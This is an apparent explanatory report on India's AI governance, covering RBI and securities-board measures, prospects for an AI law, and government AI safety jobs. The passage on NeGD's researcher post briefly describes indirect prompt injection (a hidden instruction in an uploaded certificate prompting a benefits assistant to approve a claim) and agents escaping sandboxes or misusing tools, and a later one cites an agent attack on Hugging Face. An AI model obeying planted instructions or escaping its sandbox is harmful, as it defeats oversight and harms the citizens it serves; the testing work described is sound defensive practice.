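The RBI went furthest. In early June it gave banks and other firms it regulates until the end of the month to submit gap assessments, which compare a firm's defences with those it needs, on the cyber risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. For example, a bank might take three weeks to fix a serious flaw in its payment software, while CERT-In had warned that attackers were exploiting some flaws within hours. The bank would have to say how it will close that gap. The RBI required each firm's board to approve the assessment, so directors can't easily claim later that they weren't told about the risks. A deputy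 governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed on 5 June that the RBI had issued advisories and that regulators were discussing "Mythos-class" models, named after a model made by the American company Anthropic.

The draft of 24 June deals with a more ordinary danger, that a bank will rely on a model that is wrong. It covers AI and machine-learning systems and expressly includes models that a bank buys from someone else. If a small lender buys a credit-scoring tool that underrates applicants from rural districts, the RBI can hold the lender responsible for checking the tool. The lender can then refuse to buy from a vendor that won't explain how its tool works, so a sectoral regulator can influence AI developers over whom it has no direct power.

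The securities board uses the same method. It does not regulate the firms that sell trading algorithms, so it requires them to work through registered brokers and stock exchanges to test the algorithms in simulations. Every order carries an identifier, and the exchange must be able to shut off all orders from a faulty algorithm at once. This shutoff resembles the circuit breaker that Ravindran's committee recommended for high-speed trading, though the board issued its circular in February 2025, nine months before the Guidelines.

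These actions support the committee's view that sectoral regulators can act without a general law. But they are concentrated in finance, which has strong regulators and a long history of supervision. AI tutors and recruitment tools have no regulator equivalent to the RBI. The various instructions are also inconsistent. Karnataka's planning commission drafted a state bill in April that would give platforms 24 to 48 hours to act on harmful content, compared with the Election Commission's three-hour limit. If more states follow, companies that opposed a national law may start asking for one.

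### What a statute could replace

The committee had listed new laws for emerging risks as a long-term step, so a bill would bring forward the last stage of its plan. The Guidelines' voluntary measures are the most likely to be replaced. Parliament could require the transparency reports and complaint channels that the committee only encouraged. It could also make incident reporting compulsory, but legal duties usually carry penalties, and the proposed database depends on firms reporting without fear of them.

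Graded liability needs legislation because a recommendation on how to divide blame between a developer and a hospital doesn't bind a court. A statute could also cover AI agents that act without instructions, or give people a right over their own face and voice so that victims of deepfakes don't have to rely on several older rights. It could give the AIGEG powers of its own or create a different body.

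Sectoral enforcement would probably continue under an AI law. The RBI already has the expertise and powers to supervise banking, and a new regulator for AI in banks would have to build that expertise again. The techno-legal approach also seems likely to continue, because Vaishnaw said in the October speech that legislation alone could not govern AI and called for "a techno-legal solution". According to IANS, he wanted industry to take the main responsibility for tackling the risks. The law might therefore set aims, such as making synthetic video traceable, and leave companies to build the tools, though someone would still need to check that the tools work.

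India is unlikely to move to an AI law quickly. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the Act will take full effect nearly four years later. At the same pace, an AI law passed in 2027 would take full effect in about 2031. The government can impose binding duties sooner by making more rules under the IT Act. The synthetic-media rules made under that Act came into force ten days after MeitY notified them.

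## What jobs and other openings have followed, and who can get them?

Few new jobs have followed the Guidelines so far. In 2026 the government advertised a handful of posts in AI safety and governance, nearly all temporary contracts in Delhi. Nobody can apply for a seat on the AIGEG or the TPEC, because MeitY gave the seats to office-holders, industry bodies and two professors it chose. People employed outside government also influence policy through research, standards work and legal advice.

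### Three posts in AI safety

The Digital India Corporation (DIC), a company that MeitY set up, advertises most of these jobs on its website. DIC includes the IndiaAI division, which runs the IndiaAI Mission, and the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which manages digital government services such as the document wallet DigiLocker. Three of DIC's 2026 notices, each for a single post, deal directly with AI safety.

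| | Director, IndiaAI Safety Institute | General Manager, Safe & Trust | AI Safety Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | IndiaAI | IndiaAI | NeGD |
| Applications closed | 2 June | 21 September | 23 August |
| Main duties | Settle the institute's scope, build its team, oversee model testing | Run the Safe & Trusted AI pillar, help set up the institute | Attack and audit government AI systems |
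| Terms | Contract, New Delhi | Contract, Delhi | Contract, Delhi |
| Pay, qualifications, experience, contract length | Not in the listing | Not in the listing | Not in the listing |

The director's job is the most senior and the least defined. According to Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026), the director would finalise the AISI's scope of work, recruit its researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and build the partnerships that the hub model depends on. The director would also oversee model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Whoever is appointed could therefore shape much of what the AISI becomes, although they would answer to a higher "competent authority".

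IndiaAI gave applicants thirteen days, and there was no public sign of an appointment by early December. The Mission's leadership changed three days after the deadline, which may have delayed one. In October its new chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that the Mission would add to its 13 safety projects after the "formal constitution" of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The drafting committee had described the AISI as already established. Both can be true, because the Mission can fund projects and recruit partners under the institute's name before it has a director or a formal structure. But outsiders evidently saw little of the institute. On 1 October, Hindustan Times published an opinion article headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

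Digital India Corporation's *General Manager* (2026) lists supporting the institute's "establishment and build-out" among the general manager's duties, which also suggests that the institute was unfinished. Of the three jobs, this one is the closest to policy work. The general manager would design grants for researchers and start-ups, work with regulators and standards bodies on guardrails, and turn foreign developments in safety policy into recommendations for the Mission. The grants would probably be small, given the pillar's budget. It is unclear whether IndiaAI has filled the post.

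Digital India Corporation's *AI Safety Researcher* (2026) describes a post at NeGD, not the AISI, for someone to test products made by NeGD's own teams, such as systems that read documents, score cases for fraud or match faces. Security is listed first. For example, the researcher would run membership inference attacks, which probe a finished model to find out whether a particular citizen's record was in its training data. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak. The researcher would also test for indirect prompt injection, such as whether a benefits assistant approves a claim because the applicant hid an instruction to do so in an uploaded certificate. It is unclear whether NeGD has filled this post either.

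The researcher would also measure how often systems invent answers, and audit them for bias. The bias audits involve policy choices. Suppose a model flags claims as fraudulent (Ŷ = 1), Y records whether each claim really is fraudulent, and A is the claimant's district. Two of the measures NeGD names are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every district.
- Equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every district, both for frauds (y = 1) and for honest claims (y = 0).

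Suppose a model checks for fraud in two districts with 1,000 claims each, of which 200 are fraudulent in the first and 100 in the second. In both, it catches 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claims, so it satisfies equalised odds. But it flags 200 claims in the first district and 125 in the second, so it fails demographic parity. Its flags are also wrong 20 per cent of the time in the first district and 36 per cent of the time in the second. Somebody has to decide which of these inequalities matters more, and without clear instructions, that could be a single contractor.

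### What the notices leave out

None of the three notices mentions loss of control or the possibility that an AI system might deceive its testers. NeGD's notice comes closest, because its researcher would test whether AI agents can escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or misuse their tools. This work is useful, but it doesn't include studying why an agent might try to escape or how people could keep control of one that did. The director could commission such research under a general duty to monitor emerging risks. The Mission's leaders know about the problem, since Shrivastava has publicly cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the computer systems of the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for guardrails.

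NeGD's priorities are defensible, because a fraud-scoring system that wrongly stops people's benefits does immediate harm and one researcher can't study everything. The omission matters more for the AISI, which has a much wider remit.

Some private and foreign employers do more basic research. Fujitsu's *Senior Researcher* (2026) is a post in Bangalore for foundational research on the safety and security of language models and agents, including alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend). The closest foreign match to NeGD's post is probably the University of Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026), which covers both safety and security and pays £35,681 to £39,424 a year. It is also temporary, ending in October 2027 unless Oxford extends it.

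Researchers in India are also well placed to create AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said at the October event that India had not produced a single one, Business Standard reported. A benchmark for India might check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Bhojpuri, or in the mixture of Hindi and English that many people type.

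### Routes into government

Career officials hold the top posts. webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes the Mission's new chief as a 1998 entrant to the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service. Vijay trained as an engineer and managed spending for the state of Maharashtra before running the authority behind Aadhaar. Entrants to this service and to the foreign service take the same annual examination, which is open to Indian citizens with a degree in any subject. In recent years, general-category candidates have had to be between 21 and 32 and have been allowed up to six attempts. The government then decides where officers work, so someone who joins to work on AI may spend years on something else.

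MeitY also employs its own scientists, who rise through lettered grades and generally need a science or engineering degree. At C-DOT, the government's telecoms research centre, new scientists in regular posts at grades B to D start with five years on contract, including a year's probation, according to centralstatejobs.in's *C-DOT AI Expert Scientist Recruitment 2026* (2026). C-DOT was also hiring an AI expert with seven to ten years' experience in AI-related cybersecurity, on a three-year term that could be extended by two years.

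Secondment, called deputation in India, is for people who already have a secure public job. NeGD offered two posts this way in Digital India Corporation's notice *Director/Director*. They were open to officers in regular positions in central or state government, public companies and statutory bodies, but not to private-sector applicants.

Lateral entry, the hiring of outside specialists into senior ministry posts, is an unreliable route. In August 2024 the Union Public Service Commission, which runs the civil service examination, advertised 45 such posts. It cancelled the advertisement within days at the government's request, after a dispute over the lack of reserved places for disadvantaged castes and tribes.

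For most outsiders that leaves contract posts. IndiaAI set out full terms for a junior project manager in the safety pillar in Digital India Corporation's *Assistant Manager* (2026), published on 1 January. Applicants needed:

- a bachelor's degree in engineering, economics, public policy, business administration or a related field, and preferably a master's;
- at least two years' experience in technology policy;
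- another two years in project management or similar work.

The post was "purely temporary" and gave no claim to a permanent job, and IndiaAI could dismiss the holder with one month's notice or a month's pay. The notice did not list a salary. These terms applied to one junior post, and IndiaAI may have offered the director better ones. Contract lengths elsewhere in DIC vary. NeGD (2026) offered one year, extendable, with an age limit of 55, while a list of vacancies from Digital India Corporation (2026) includes a programme manager's job with an initial two-year contract.

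The same list shows that over two days in May, IndiaAI advertised six posts in application development and one in safety, the AISI directorship.

### Who gets to write policy

The committee that wrote the Guidelines had eleven members, and its membership is better evidence of who influences policy than any job notice. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* list them with their affiliations:

- **Ministry officials:** Abhishek Singh, Kavita Bhatia and Abhishek Aggarwal of MeitY, and Avinash Agarwal of the telecoms department.
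- **IndiaAI:** Kalika Bali, an adviser on safe and trusted AI, and Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan, a deputy general manager and the lead writer.
- **NITI Aayog:** two fellows, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty.
- **Outside government:** Ravindran of IIT Madras, Matthan of the law firm Trilegal, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of iSPIRT.

Outsiders can join, but most of those who did were already well known to the government. Ravindran, Ghosh and Sharma had served on the earlier subcommittee. Mohanty had co-written the 2024 interview study of Indian AI regulation. No member came from a trade union, a consumer group or a sectoral regulator.

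The lead writer's job is more encouraging for people earlier in their careers. IndiaAI advertised two contract posts for deputy general managers in May, so someone hired into one could plausibly draft national policy. But they would be writing for a committee and would have less freedom than its members to disagree with the ministry.

Published work is another way to reach such a committee. The Guidelines cite work by Ravindran, Matthan, Mohanty and Avinash Agarwal, as well as publications from iSPIRT, NITI Aayog and MeitY, to which other members belonged. This suggests that the committee drew largely on its own members and their organisations. But the Guidelines also cite an article by Shourya Shekhar on copyright and AI training from the student-run *Law School Policy Review*.

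Advisory seats elsewhere also tend to go to established people. Kanchwala reported in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board* that BharatGen, a government-backed AI company, had appointed eight advisers, including the head of a stock exchange and two former deputy chiefs of the armed forces. The board has no decision-making powers.

### Openings outside the ministries

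**Regulators** recruit through their own examinations. The RBI hires general officers this way, and the securities board has separate streams for lawyers and IT specialists. The jobs are permanent, and both regulators have enforcement powers. But recruits join as general staff and may not work on AI, even though the RBI's demands on banks have created more AI work.

Work on **standards bodies** is unpaid but offers influence. The Bureau of Indian Standards has an AI committee, LITD 30, whose members mostly represent companies, universities and public bodies. All 26 published standards that the Guidelines list are Indian adoptions of international ones, so an Indian expert who wants to change the content of such a standard has to get involved while the international committee to which LITD 30 contributes is still drafting it. Five more were under development, including one on benchmarking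 AI systems, which is relevant to Vatsa's complaint.

**Foreign-policy work** may grow. In October a parliamentary committee expressed surprise that India had no single written strategy linking technology with foreign policy. Hindustan Times' *Parliamentary panel asks for a public tech strategy* (2026) reports that the committee recommended a "technology diplomacy strategy" for the foreign ministry. Shrivastava wants India included in talks on AI safety rules, which he said China and the United States should not settle alone. Neither statement creates a job, and for now India recruits diplomats mainly through the civil service examination.

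**Universities** can offer policy work to people who don't qualify for technical posts. In March 2025, before the Guidelines were published, Ashoka University (2025) advertised for a research associate to help the World Health Organization develop a strategy on AI in health for South-East Asia. The university accepted degrees in law and public health as well as computer science. The AISI's partner cells and any new safety projects could create similar posts.

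**Fellowships and internships** are mainly for students. The IndiaAI fellowships support undergraduate, master's and doctoral students working on AI, but do not lead automatically to a government job. NeGD's 2026 summer programme had twelve internships, five of them in programme management and none specifically in AI policy.

**Industry bodies and think tanks** employ policy staff directly. NASSCOM has a seat on the TPEC and publishes a responsible AI playbook that the drafting committee cited, so its staff can influence policy through both the TPEC and voluntary codes. J-PAL South Asia, a research centre that tests anti-poverty programmes, has advertised two posts on AI for social good. The *Policy Manager* post requires a master's degree and at least five years' experience, and the *Senior Manager / Lead* post requires eight to twelve years. Both jobs include fundraising, so the policy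 work depends partly on donors.

### Security, independence and access

A one-year contract is a serious drawback for safety work. Suppose that a month before a minister is due to launch a face-matching system, a researcher finds that it fails for elderly people. If the researcher's own division is building the system and can end the contract with a month's notice, the researcher could lose the job for reporting the problem. A university researcher could publish the same finding with less risk, but might never get access to the system.

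Short contracts are common abroad too. GovAI, a research organisation in Britain that studies AI governance, offers a *Visiting Position* that lasts twelve months and is not renewable. GovAI does publish salary information, listing a typical London salary of £80,000 to £100,000 for its *Research Fellow* role, and it can sponsor British and American visas. It also considers candidates based elsewhere, although it prefers people who study one government's policies to live near that government.

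Citizenship rules affect permanent government jobs most. IndiaAI's January notice has no citizenship condition, though a foreign applicant would still need permission to work in India. Indians who want government AI safety jobs abroad also face barriers. For example, the British post *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, reposted by IT Jobs Watch, requires security clearance, and applicants must have lived in the UK for at least two years to get it.

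In return, the Indian posts offer access. Because so few people do this work, a junior employee may sit in on meetings with regulators and foreign officials. The assistant manager described in Digital India Corporation's *Assistant Manager, Safe & Trusted AI Pillar* (2026) would organise those meetings, take minutes and help prepare briefing notes. Much of that is administration, but it shows a newcomer how decisions are made. Because the field is small, though, there are few other employers if the contract ends.

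### Two cases

For a machine-learning engineer with a bachelor's degree and six years' experience building fraud models for a bank, the best match would have been NeGD's safety researcher post, though its detailed requirements might have ruled the engineer out. Digital India Corporation's *Senior Security Engineer* post covers similar attacks on language models and agents, so attack testing is a skill worth learning. Fujitsu's post is for someone at doctoral level, and C-DOT asks for at least a year more experience than the engineer has, and in cybersecurity. The engineer would also not qualify for the junior management job in the January notice, because it requires two years in technology policy and building models does not count.

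An ordinary engineering post might be an easier way in. NeGD was hiring two senior machine-learning engineers in June and wanted five to ten years' experience, according to centralstatejobs.in's *NeGD Senior AI/ML and MLOps Recruitment 2026* (2026). The engineer would build systems rather than test them, but would learn how the government buys and uses AI. They could also build a safety benchmark in Telugu without anyone's permission. NeGD wanted its researcher to publish such test sets, so a good one would be direct evidence of ability.

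A lawyer in Delhi might have spent five years at a technology practice, including two advising on data protection policy. That work is close to what DIC wanted in May, when it sought a techno-legal consultant to work out what the Digital Personal Data Protection Act requires. IndiaAI's in-house post, described in Digital India Corporation's *Manager* (2026), covers data protection and governance but also contracts, procurement and employment disputes. It would better suit someone who wants to work inside the Mission than someone who wants to write AI policy. The January management post did not list law among its accepted degrees, so the lawyer would have had to argue that law was a related field. The lawyer would also have needed to show two years of project management.

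This lawyer may have more influence by staying at the firm for now. Matthan joined the drafting committee as a law-firm partner, and the government still has to write an AI law. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY has delayed the government's consultation paper, but the paper should let any lawyer comment on who is liable when an AI system causes harm. A firm's clients may have a stake in that answer, so a lawyer who comments should say whether they are speaking for a client.
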